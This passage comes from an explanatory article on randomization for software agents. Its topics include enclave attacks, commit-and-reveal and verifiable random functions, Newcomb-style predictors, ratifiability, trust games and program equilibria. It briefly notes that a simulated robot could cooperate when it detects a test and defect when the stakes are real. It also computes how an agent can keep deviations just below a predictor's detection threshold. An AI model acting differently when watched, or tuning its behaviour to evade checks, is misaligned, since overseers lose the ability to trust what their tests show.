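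Researchers had published two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, a few weeks earlier. WireTap read encrypted memory passively, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses so that the attacker could read and change protected data (Intel, 2025). The WireTap researchers also extracted attestation keys, according to The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025). The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. All three attacks need physical access to the server, and both chipmakers exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail.

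*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a $159 device that makes memory discard selected writes. The processor later reads the old data without detecting that it is out of date. This is a form of rewinding inside the enclave, and it could in principle make an agent reuse an old counter or generator state. The researchers used the device to switch an Intel enclave into debugging mode and read its memory, and to make a rogue machine pass attestation.

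Two attacks on AMD's enclaves that became public in November 2026 require no hardware tampering. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up software can use the first, Mior, to read and change protected memory and to forge attestations. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The second, Skyfall, needs control of only the hypervisor, and its discoverers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD has prepared fixes for both but planned to give server makers the firmware for Mior only in December, so some servers are probably still exposed.

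Attestation can also fail even when the enclave is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found a way to divert a customer's connection to a compromised machine after the customer has verified a legitimate one. The team tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

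A rival who knows the fund's draws costs it an extra $5,000 a day, so the price of these devices would not deter the rival. The harder part would be getting access to the server, which depends on who runs the data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. A fund that can run its agent on its own hardware avoids the problem by keeping the key there.

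### Proving that a draw was honest

A private key creates a new difficulty, because the supplier can't check that the agent used it fairly. If the agent inspects five shipments in a row, which happens by chance about once in 400 such runs, the supplier may suspect that the retailer is picking on it. The retailer can answer this with a commit-and-reveal scheme:

1. Before the month's first shipment, the retailer picks a random 256-bit key and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the key.
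2. During the month, the agent uses the key and the shipment numbers to make its draws.
3. At the end of the month, the retailer publishes the key and picks a new one. The supplier checks that the key matches the hash, then recomputes every draw.

The hash doesn't reveal the key, because good hash functions appear to be one-way. It also prevents the retailer from switching keys later, since nobody knows a feasible way to find a second key with the same hash. Like a seed, the key has to be long and random, or the supplier could find it by trying every possibility.

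The retailer could still cheat by trying many keys before it publishes the hash, and it would need about 400 tries to find one that inspects five particular shipments. To prevent this, the supplier can announce a random number after it sees the hash, and the agent can include that number in every input. The retailer can then no longer aim for particular results, and neither can the supplier, because it doesn't know the key. Manuel Blum described a similar protocol in 1981 as a way to flip a coin by telephone. The two sides also need to agree to treat a retailer that fails to reveal its key as having cheated. Otherwise, after a suspicious month, the retailer could claim to have lost the key.

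A verifiable random function lets the retailer prove each draw immediately after making it, without ever revealing the key. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced the idea. The retailer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each shipment number, the secret key produces a random-looking result and a proof, and anyone can check both with the public key. Even someone who has seen many earlier results can't predict a new one without its proof. Only one result per shipment number can pass the check, so the retailer can't choose among several.

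RSA signatures are one simple way to build such a function. With toy numbers, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. For shipment 5, the agent raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the proof. The supplier checks it by raising 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and dividing by 33, which leaves 5, the shipment number. No other number from 0 to 32 passes this check. Both sides then hash the 14 to get u, the value that decides whether the shipment is inspected. With numbers this small, the supplier could find the 14 by trial and error, but real keys have more than 600 digits.

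Schorn (2020), in *Reviewing Verifiable Random Functions*, attributes the recent popularity of these functions to their uses in blockchains. Their disadvantage is that they depend on public-key cryptography, which probably contains the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. A supplier that could break RSA could work out every future inspection from the public key. Commit-and-reveal avoids this dependence because it needs only a hash function.

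### Who can still predict the draw

Both methods prove that the agent followed its rule, but not that the draws were secret. The retailer and any employee with access to the key can predict every inspection. A draw is therefore unpredictable only to those without the key, and the supplier may find it cheaper to bribe someone who has it than to attack an enclave.

The retailer can make this harder by giving separate keys to two employees. Each key produces its own number for a shipment, and the agent adds the two and drops any whole part. If the numbers are 0.6182 and 0.7411, the sum is 1.3593, so u is 0.3593 and the agent lets the shipment through. Someone who knows only one number learns nothing about u, because the other is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The supplier would have to bribe both employees or get into the machine where the agent adds the numbers.

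## Predictors that respond to predicted probabilities

A private key hides the retailer's draws but not its 30% inspection rate. Exposing the rate does no harm if the supplier only wants to avoid being caught, but a key doesn't protect an agent from predictors that reward or punish it for its probabilities.

### How many runs it takes

If a language model answers with a single word, a copy-holder needs to run it only once, because the run shows the probabilities that the model passes to the sampler. If the model reasons first, the probabilities depend on text it hasn't written yet, so the copy-holder has to estimate them from repeated runs. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) notes that even someone with an agent's source code may be unable to work out its exact probabilities, but can always estimate them this way.

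An estimate of a probability p from n runs has a standard error (its typical error) of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is five percentage points for 100 runs of an even choice. Small departures from certainty are easier to detect. If an agent does something unusual 1% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At ten seconds a run, 300 runs take 50 minutes on one machine.

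It is much harder to tell which of two nearly equal options is more likely. If the agent chooses one option 51% of the time, the copy-holder needs about 6,800 runs for a 95% chance that the agent chooses that option in most of them. At 50.1%, the copy-holder needs about 680,000.

### Four rules for filling the opaque box

Suppose a software agent faces Newcomb's problem. It takes only the opaque box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. The predictor has a copy of the agent but not its key, so it can't foresee the draw. Write F(p) for the chance that the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent gets the million whenever that box is full, and an extra $1,000 whenever it takes both, so its average payoff is:

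V(p) = 1,000,000 × F(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The best p depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box.

Under Nozick's 1969 rule, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomize consciously, for example by flipping a coin or choosing by the colour of the next object it sees. F is then 1 when the agent always takes one box and 0 for every other p. An agent that takes one box 99.99% of the time earns 10 cents on average.

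A predictor that maximizes its accuracy would fill the box if p is above one half. In one well-known scheme for exploiting this rule, the agent flips two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails. It takes one box 75% of the time (p = 0.75), so the predictor fills the box and the agent earns an average of $1,000,250. At p = 0.51 it would earn an average of $1,000,490. The average approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half, but no p is best, because the agent can always earn slightly more by choosing a value closer to one half.

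The two-coin scheme gains $250 even if the predictor makes random mistakes. With a 1% error rate, always taking one box earns an average of $990,000 and the scheme earns $990,250. But the scheme fails if the predictor can foresee the coin tosses, or has the seed of a program that simulates them. The box is then empty whenever the agent takes both, and the average falls to $750,250.

The predictor could also run its copy once and fill the box if the copy takes one box, so F(p) = p. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, used this rule to argue that flipping a coin does not avoid Newcomb's problem. The agent's average payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which rises by $9,990 for every percentage point added to p, so the best p is 1. When readers objected that quantum events are unpredictable, Aaronson replied that the predictor needs to know only the probabilities.

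Neal observes that under this rule EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories disagree as they do in the original problem. But the predictor may not be accurate, since it is right only half the time if the agent mixes evenly.

The last rule is to run the copy three times and follow the majority. All three runs take one box with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the chance of a full box is 3p² − 2p³. The agent can gain by taking both boxes very occasionally, because a single run that takes both doesn't change the majority. The best p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. That earns an average of 17 cents from the transparent box. The chance that at least two of the three runs take both boxes is about 1 in 12 million, which costs 8 cents on average. The agent averages about 8 cents more than if it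 always took one box.

| When the predictor fills the opaque box | Chance that it is full | Best p | Average payoff at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the agent is certain to take one box (Nozick) | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If p is above one half | 1 if p > ½, otherwise 0 | Just above ½ | Just under $1,000,500 |
| If one sampled run takes one box | p | 1 | $1,000,000 |
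| If at least two of three sampled runs take one box | 3p² − 2p³ | About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |

### More runs give the agent more room

As the number of runs grows, following the majority becomes more like the threshold rule:

| Runs the predictor samples | Best p | Gain over always taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
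| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |

A predictor that samples 1,001 runs and goes by the majority knows the agent's probabilities far better than one that samples a single run, yet the agent can be much less consistent when facing it. The agent can take both boxes 43% of the time and still almost always find the million, because it will almost certainly take one box in most of the 1,001 runs.

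If the predictor wants the agent to take one box, it should use a single run or a stricter test, such as filling the box only if the agent takes one box in all of 300 sampled runs. An agent that takes both boxes 1% of the time would find the box full only about 5% of the time under this stricter test and earn an average of about $49,000. The best p is 1, as under Nozick's rule, but the predictor can apply this test without knowing the exact probabilities.

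The predictor could also raise the threshold. If it fills the box only when p is above 0.9995, the agent can gain at most 50 cents by randomizing. But the predictor would need about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching an agent that takes both boxes 0.05% of the time.

Randomizing also changes what a predictor's accuracy means. Neal imagines that half the participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee anyone's draw, is right 80% of the time. To an outside observer, it looks like any other predictor with 80% accuracy. But a participant who has chosen 0.8 can work out that the predictor expects one box and has put the million in it. If the draw then comes out as one box, the participant gives up $1,000 by following it.

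### Ratifiable choices

An agent that would ignore its draw in that situation doesn't take one box 80% of the time, and anyone with a copy of the agent would discover this by running it. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if CDT still judges it best once the agent knows it will make that choice. For a random choice, this means that every action the draw might select must have the highest expected payoff, given how the predictor responds to the probabilities.

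None of the best values of p in Newcomb's problem meets this condition. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is and whichever of the four rules the predictor uses. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and it earns $1,000.

In some other problems, the ratifiable choice is also the best. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted the traveller would choose. Bell and colleagues give the traveller 10 for escaping and 0 for meeting Death, and assume that Death picks each city with the same probability as the traveller. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability a, Damascus is worth 10a on average and Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a). These are equal only when a is one half, so choosing each city half the time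 is the only ratifiable choice. It earns 5 on average, while a traveller who always picks the same city gets 0.

The probabilities need not be even. Bell and colleagues consider a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5a on average and Damascus is worth 10a, so the two are equal when a is two-thirds. That probability is again both the only ratifiable choice and the best one.

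The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that a ratifiable choice always exists if the payoff depends only on the agent's action and a finite number of sampled runs. The expected payoff is then a continuous function of p, such as 3p² − 2p³, so a tiny change in p can change it only by a tiny amount.

With two actions, the proof is short. Let D(p) be how much better the first action is than the second when the agent takes the first with probability p and the predictor responds to that p. If D(1) is zero or more, always taking the first action is ratifiable. If D(0) is zero or less, always taking the second is ratifiable. Otherwise, D(0) is positive and D(1) is negative, so D equals zero at some p in between because it is continuous. The two actions are equally good at that p, so the mix is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove the result for any finite number of actions with Kakutani's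 fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to show that equilibria exist.

A predictor that responds to exact probabilities can leave the agent with no ratifiable choice. Suppose the rival trader can read the fund's probabilities from its code. If the program always picks the same exchange, the rival stands there. If the program randomizes at all, the rival stands at North. A fund that always picks one exchange would therefore do better at the other. A fund that randomizes would do better at South, but its draw sometimes sends it North. North's advantage over South drops from $10,000 to −$10,000 as soon as p, the probability of going North, rises above zero, so no value of p makes the two exchanges equally good.

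Now suppose the rival has to estimate the probabilities from 100 runs, and stands at South only if all 100 choose South. The fund then has a ratifiable mix, which is to go North 0.69% of the time. With that mix, the rival is equally likely to be at either exchange, and the fund loses an average of $5,000 a day.

But the fund can do much better by going North 4.5% of the time. The rival's sample will then almost certainly include at least one run that chooses North, so the rival will stand at North while the fund usually goes South. The average loss falls to about $540 a day. This mix isn't ratifiable, because a fund that knows the rival is almost certainly at North would rather go South every time. But if the fund did that, all 100 runs in the rival's next sample would choose South.

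The continuity result also assumes that the agent will accept a small chance of a bad outcome for a large enough benefit. Suppose instead the agent cares more about avoiding some punishment than about any amount of money. A predictor could run the copy twice and punish the agent if the two runs differ. Even slight randomizing would then carry a risk that no amount of money could offset.

### What a learning agent settles on

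An agent that learns from experience may end up with a ratifiable choice even if a different one would earn it more. Bell and colleagues studied this in reinforcement learning, with a self-driving car as their main example. If other drivers learn that a certain type of car rarely takes risks, they may cut it off more often. An experiment that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day would miss this effect, because the other drivers don't know which style the car is using.

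A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries the others. In one version of Newcomb's problem for such learners, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the agent takes only that box, as it would if the predictor sampled one run of the agent and filled the box according to the result.

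Suppose the agent starts by taking one box half the time. Taking one box earns an average of 5 and taking both earns an average of 10, so the agent begins to take both more often. The opaque box is then full less often and both averages fall, but taking both still earns 5 more. The agent ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could earn 10 by always taking one.

They proved that this pattern is general. If a learner increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates become accurate, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move towards it. The result is weaker if the learner stops exploring, because its estimates for actions it no longer tries may be wrong. For example, it could settle on taking one box only because it has stopped trying two.

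Some learners never settle. A common type, called ε-greedy, usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, with a probability such as 99%, and otherwise tries another. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, which this learner never plays, so Death is nearly always in the city the learner currently rates higher. With a 1% exploration rate, the learner earns about 0.2 on average, compared with 5 for an even mix. It keeps switching cities as its estimates change, so over a long period it may visit both about equally often and appear to be playing the even mix.

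Another type, the softmax learner, turns its reward estimates into action probabilities with the same formula that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities. Its temperature falls over time, so it becomes less random. In simulations of the uneven version of Death in Damascus, softmax learners reliably found the right mix if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix. In this problem, a softmax learner that gets close to the even mix tends to move away again, and they proved that the learner almost surely never settles on any policy.

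They suspect that the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing subtracts ten times as much reward as winning adds and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners kept cycling between moves, and the cycles grew longer over time. They could not prove that this continues forever. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities, some value-based learners do learn to play all three moves with equal probability.

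These failures arise because the learner compares actions while its policy stays nearly the same. A learner that compared whole policies could avoid them. In the Newcomb example, it could take one box every time for a while, then take both every time, and compare the average rewards, which are 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a whole policy's reward, but leave open how practical this is. The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of situations an agent can face.

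*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents an agent that considers a range of hypotheses about its environment, including some in which the rewards depend on its policy, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. The agent works only on problems with a single state, such as Newcomb's problem, so the paper does not yet show how a self-driving car could learn in traffic that reacts to its reputation.

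### Whether a predictor may punish randomizing

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rule like Nozick's is a fair test of how an agent chooses. Some problems are plainly unfair. In the blog post *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019), for example, an overseer pays $10 to agents that follow CDT and nothing to anyone else. CDT agents do better there, but this is no reason to adopt CDT, since someone could invent a similar overseer for any theory.

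Neal calls Nozick's rule an "unmotivated restriction." He compares it to leaving the box empty if the participant thinks about logarithms while deciding. People commonly randomize in games, and he finds it odd to forbid them from doing so here.

In January 2021, Oesterheld opened an online discussion of *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a paper he had written with Vincent Conitzer. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, a seller tries to predict which box a buyer will choose. A commenter who taught game theory said he would flip a coin. Oesterheld replied that the seller could empty both boxes whenever she predicted a coin flip.

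Another commenter objected that this was unfair in the same way as punishing an agent for using a particular decision theory. In this commenter's view, a predictor may predict what the agent will do, and may sample its behaviour any finite number of times if the agent randomizes, but may not react to the randomization itself. The commenter argued that problems that allow this can make any approach look bad, so no interesting theory can come from them.

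Oesterheld disagreed, because he regards a probability distribution over actions as part of an agent's behaviour. An agent that can randomize chooses a distribution, just as it would otherwise choose an action. He agreed that a fair problem should not reward or punish an agent for some uses of randomness, such as flipping a coin to decide which option to evaluate first when this has no effect on what it finally does. He made the same distinction about the type of arithmetic an agent uses. He noted that even an agent with a perfect source of random noise has to decide whether to use it, and a predictor may be able to foresee that decision.

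Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, argued that people can sometimes predict that someone will randomize, and that AI systems might face such situations when the stakes are extremely high. He thought that if a theory loses money in these situations, this counts against it even if they are rare. The objector replied that people can sometimes also predict which decision theory an agent uses, and Kokotajlo agreed that punishing an agent for its theory would be unfair. So a situation isn't a good test just because it could occur. Kokotajlo answered that predicting randomization, unlike predicting the agent's theory, raises interesting questions about how to choose.

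The continuity result implies that a ratifiable choice always exists under the objector's limit, which allows predictors only to sample. If predictors may react to exact probabilities, a ratifiable choice may not exist. This matters most to someone who thinks that rational choices have to be ratifiable, a view Oesterheld does not find plausible. He pointed out that EDT, for example, can rank distributions in the same way that it ranks actions, even when the payoff jumps.

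Some people would count far fewer problems as fair. In the 2019 post, jaek doubted that any problem is fair if others have the agent's source code or copies of the agent, but acknowledged that an AI might face such a problem. The commenter Vaniver replied that agents would probably read each other's code fairly soon, and asked what would be gained by calling such problems unfair. Vaniver's own answer was that no theory can do well everywhere, so it makes sense to accept poor results in worlds that don't exist in return for better results in worlds that do.

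By that standard, a predictor that punishes randomizing is a reasonable test for software. A supplier that refused to deal with agents that choose at random could enforce this policy against the retailer's agent without running it, because the supplier could read the probability of 0.30 in the agent's code.

Nozick's rule would be harder to apply literally to a language model. At a temperature of 1 and with no filter, the model gives nearly every token at least a tiny probability, so even a model that strongly prefers one box is not quite certain to take it. If its chance of doing otherwise is one in a trillion, the copy-holder would need about three trillion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it deviate. A predictor that could read the exact probabilities would leave the box empty for almost every such model, unless it ignored deviations below some small threshold. The model could then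 gain a little by keeping its chance of deviating just below that threshold.

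## When being unpredictable costs the agent

A fund or an inspector gains by keeping its random draws secret. An agent that needs someone's trust can lose by it, because the other side has to decide whether to rely on a choice it can't foresee. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, an investor, and Bob, who has a robot acting for him. If Alice lends Bob $100,000, he makes a profit of $40,000. The robot can then cooperate and split the profit evenly, or defect and keep Alice's money. Alice can also walk out. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

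| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob gets more by defecting if Alice trusts him, and his choice makes no difference if she walks out. Alice therefore expects the robot to defect, so she walks out and both get nothing.

### Learning the robot's action

Suppose Bob shares the robot's code, and Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) assumed that a simulation reveals the robot's actual action, including the result of any random draw, which makes Alice an outcome predictor.

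If Bob expected Alice to simulate every time, he would always cooperate, and she could save $2,000 by trusting him blindly. But if she always trusted him blindly, he would defect. In equilibrium, both randomize. Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. In thousands of dollars, blind trust earns her an average of 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 17.6, and simulating earns her 0.98 × 20 − 2, which is also 17.6. A cooperating robot always earns Bob 20. A defecting robot earns him 100, but only in the 20% of cases where Alice doesn't simulate, so it also averages 20.

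Alice is now $17,600 better off than without simulation, and Bob is $20,000 better off. Alice must still keep secret when she will skip the simulation, because Bob would defect on those occasions if he knew. She would not simulate more often if simulation were cheaper. At $1,000, she would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate leaves Bob indifferent, but Bob's rate of defection would fall to 1%.

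Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which both players would gain if Bob could commit to a single action. They proved that, apart from some cases with tied payoffs, every such game has an equilibrium that is better for both players when simulation takes few enough resources. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, remains, so simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it.

### Learning only the probabilities

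In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues changed one assumption. The robot now has a source of randomness that Alice can't reproduce, so a simulation tells her only how often it cooperates. If it cooperates with probability x, trusting it earns Alice 120x − 100 on average and earns Bob 100 − 80x:

| How often the robot cooperates | Alice's payoff from trusting | Her payoff after paying for the simulation | Bob's payoff |
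|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

Suppose Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice still expects $18,800 from trusting it and won't walk out over a 1% risk. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to 85%, where Alice just recovers the cost of simulating.

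Bob can make the robot cooperate even less often. Once Alice has paid $2,000 for the simulation, she can't get the money back, so she will trust any robot that gives her more than nothing on average. A robot does this if it cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%.

Alice can work all this out in advance, so she doesn't pay $2,000 to simulate a robot that is worth nothing to her. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a robot that always defects. Alice walks out, and Bob ends up $20,000 worse off than if his draw had not been secret.

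Alice could prevent this if she could bind herself to reject any robot that randomizes, much as Nozick's predictor does. But when she meets a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, keeping to her rule means giving up $18,800, and Kovařík and colleagues assume she would take the money instead.

### A repair through partial trust

Now suppose Alice has a third option, which is to trust the robot partially, for example by registering the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. If the robot then cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 10. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

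Full trust is still worth 120x − 100 to Alice, and partial trust is worth 35x − 25. The two are equal when x is 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob sets x any lower, Alice switches to partial trust after simulating, and Bob's payoff drops from about 29.4 to 11.8. So he does best to stop at 88.2%, where trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice, more than the simulation costs.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both would do better still if Alice could see the draw:

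| What Alice can learn by simulating | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities, with only full trust available | $0 | $0 |
| The probabilities, with partial trust available | $3,400 | $17,200 |
| The robot's action, with or without partial trust available | $17,600 | $20,000 |

Partial trust helps because its ratio of possible gain to possible loss is 10 to 25, which is better than full trust's 20 to 100. An option with no better ratio than full trust would leave Alice no better off than walking out. Kovařík and colleagues proved that the repair works in a wider class of games with several levels of trust, provided Bob gains enough from cooperating under full trust.

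### When simulation helps in general

The repair fails if the robot can see Alice's choice before it acts. Bob could then program it to defect whenever she gives partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she gives full trust. Partial trust would cost her $25,000 and full trust would be worth nothing, so she would be no better off than in the original game. Kovařík and colleagues proved that if the simulated agent sees the other player's move before it acts, learning the agent's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assumed only that the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both.

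Simulation can also help when Alice and Bob have to agree on a project before the question of trust arises. If they prefer different projects, Alice may pay to simulate just to learn which one the robot will choose.

For an arbitrary game, it is NP-hard to tell whether learning the probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any the game already had. The proof combines a game in which simulation always produces a good outcome with one that may already have an equally good outcome without simulation. Determining whether it does is as hard as a known problem about networks. The general question is also hard when simulation reveals actions, but the 2023 paper gives a fast method that works for nearly all payoff tables when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly.

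Hiding the draw can also help both sides. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100. Bob then protects his share with a four-letter password, which Alice may try to guess. If she guesses correctly, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and ends up with −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail. Alice therefore doesn't try, and they start the business. But if she could cheaply simulate Bob's choice of password, she would steal the money. Bob would foresee this and refuse to start the business, and neither would earn the 100.

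A random password stays safe if Alice can learn only the probabilities. The 2024 paper adds such a password to the game with partial trust. Letting Alice learn the probabilities then still helps both players, but letting her learn the action drives Bob away.

### Programs that simulate each other

So far only Alice can simulate, but in a program game each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because an extra space in one makes both defect.

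A less fragile program would simulate its opponent and copy its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that first makes a random draw. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its action.

Suppose ε is 5% and both players submit this program. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain averages 19 simulations and is almost certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. A player whose program always takes the dollar gets only $1.15 on average, because the opponent gives $3 just 5% of the time.

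Each level of simulation needs a new random draw. If every simulated copy started from the same seed, it would draw the same number as the program that called it, so the chain of simulations would either stop immediately or never stop.

Cooperation is still not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that programs that ignore each other's code can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes. Two programs that always take the dollar are therefore also in equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and the programs included both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

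### What shared random bits add

Oesterheld's program can run forever when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others and ε is 5%, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and the chance that they ever end is only about 5%.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below 0.05 is the fourth, so each program treats its decision as the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To find the outcome of round one, it runs every program on the list starting at 0.02, which makes them act immediately. For round two it starts the list at 0.88, and for round three at 0.31. It then responds to the outcomes of all three rounds. Every simulation ends at 0.02, and storing the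 results keeps the running time manageable.

With a shared list, these programs can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such results, because they also allow outcomes barely better for a player than the worst punishment.

Agents can't reach some of these outcomes without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. One lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two must detect a defection together.

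Suppose the first pirate's program uses private random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate it with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection at most three-quarters of the time. Their results are independent of each other and of what the first pirate actually does. They both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they punished by defecting instead, the first pirate would still average about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here. With shared random numbers, the other two see the same simulated defection and can respond together.

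Programs that share a list of random numbers may also have private ones. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, the simulations flag any program that uses private random numbers, and the other programs can punish it. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that this may be too strict when private randomness does no harm, and said players might want to allow it for choosing a password, for example.

Running another agent's program several times can sometimes substitute for knowing its random draw. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can return $4 or nothing. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, player 2 can raise its average payoff from $2 to $2.25 by returning nothing a quarter of the time. If player 1's program requires two runs that both return $4, player 2 does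 best by always returning $4.

The same method would work in Alice's original game if simulation were free and she could commit to a rule that Bob can read. Bob's best robot cooperates about 94% of the time if Alice samples three runs, and always if she samples four. Alice would not need the seed, but she would have to keep to her rule even when trusting the robot still looked profitable.

### Publishing the seed

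If Bob publishes the robot's seed before Alice decides, she can simulate the robot and see what it will do. This makes possible the equilibrium in which she gets $17,600 and he gets $20,000. Bob no longer gains by making the robot cooperate only 83.3% of the time, because Alice can walk out in the one case in six where it would defect.

Bob has a reason to publish the seed voluntarily. Alice can see whether he has published it before she pays for a simulation. If he hasn't, she expects a robot that is worth nothing to her and leaves. Promising a robot that always cooperates would not have the same effect, because she would have to pay to check the promise, and Bob could still get away with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time.

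Alice needs the seed before she decides whether to deal with the robot. A commit-and-reveal scheme that proves afterwards that the robot drew honestly would not help, because a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time is still worth nothing to her. The published seed must also be the robot's only source of randomness, and Alice needs the inputs it will act on. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Simulation also fails if the robot can tell that it is being tested, since it could cooperate in the test and defect when the money is real.

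Bob should not publish the seed he uses for his passwords. An agent that needs both trust and secrecy should use independently generated seeds and publish only the one it uses for choices it wants others to rely on.

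## Whether a coin protects a causal decision theorist from losing money

A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem usually leaves with only $1,000, but doesn't lose anything. In the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, the agent pays to take part and loses money on average, even though it could have declined.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. For now, she can predict the result of any coin the buyer has.

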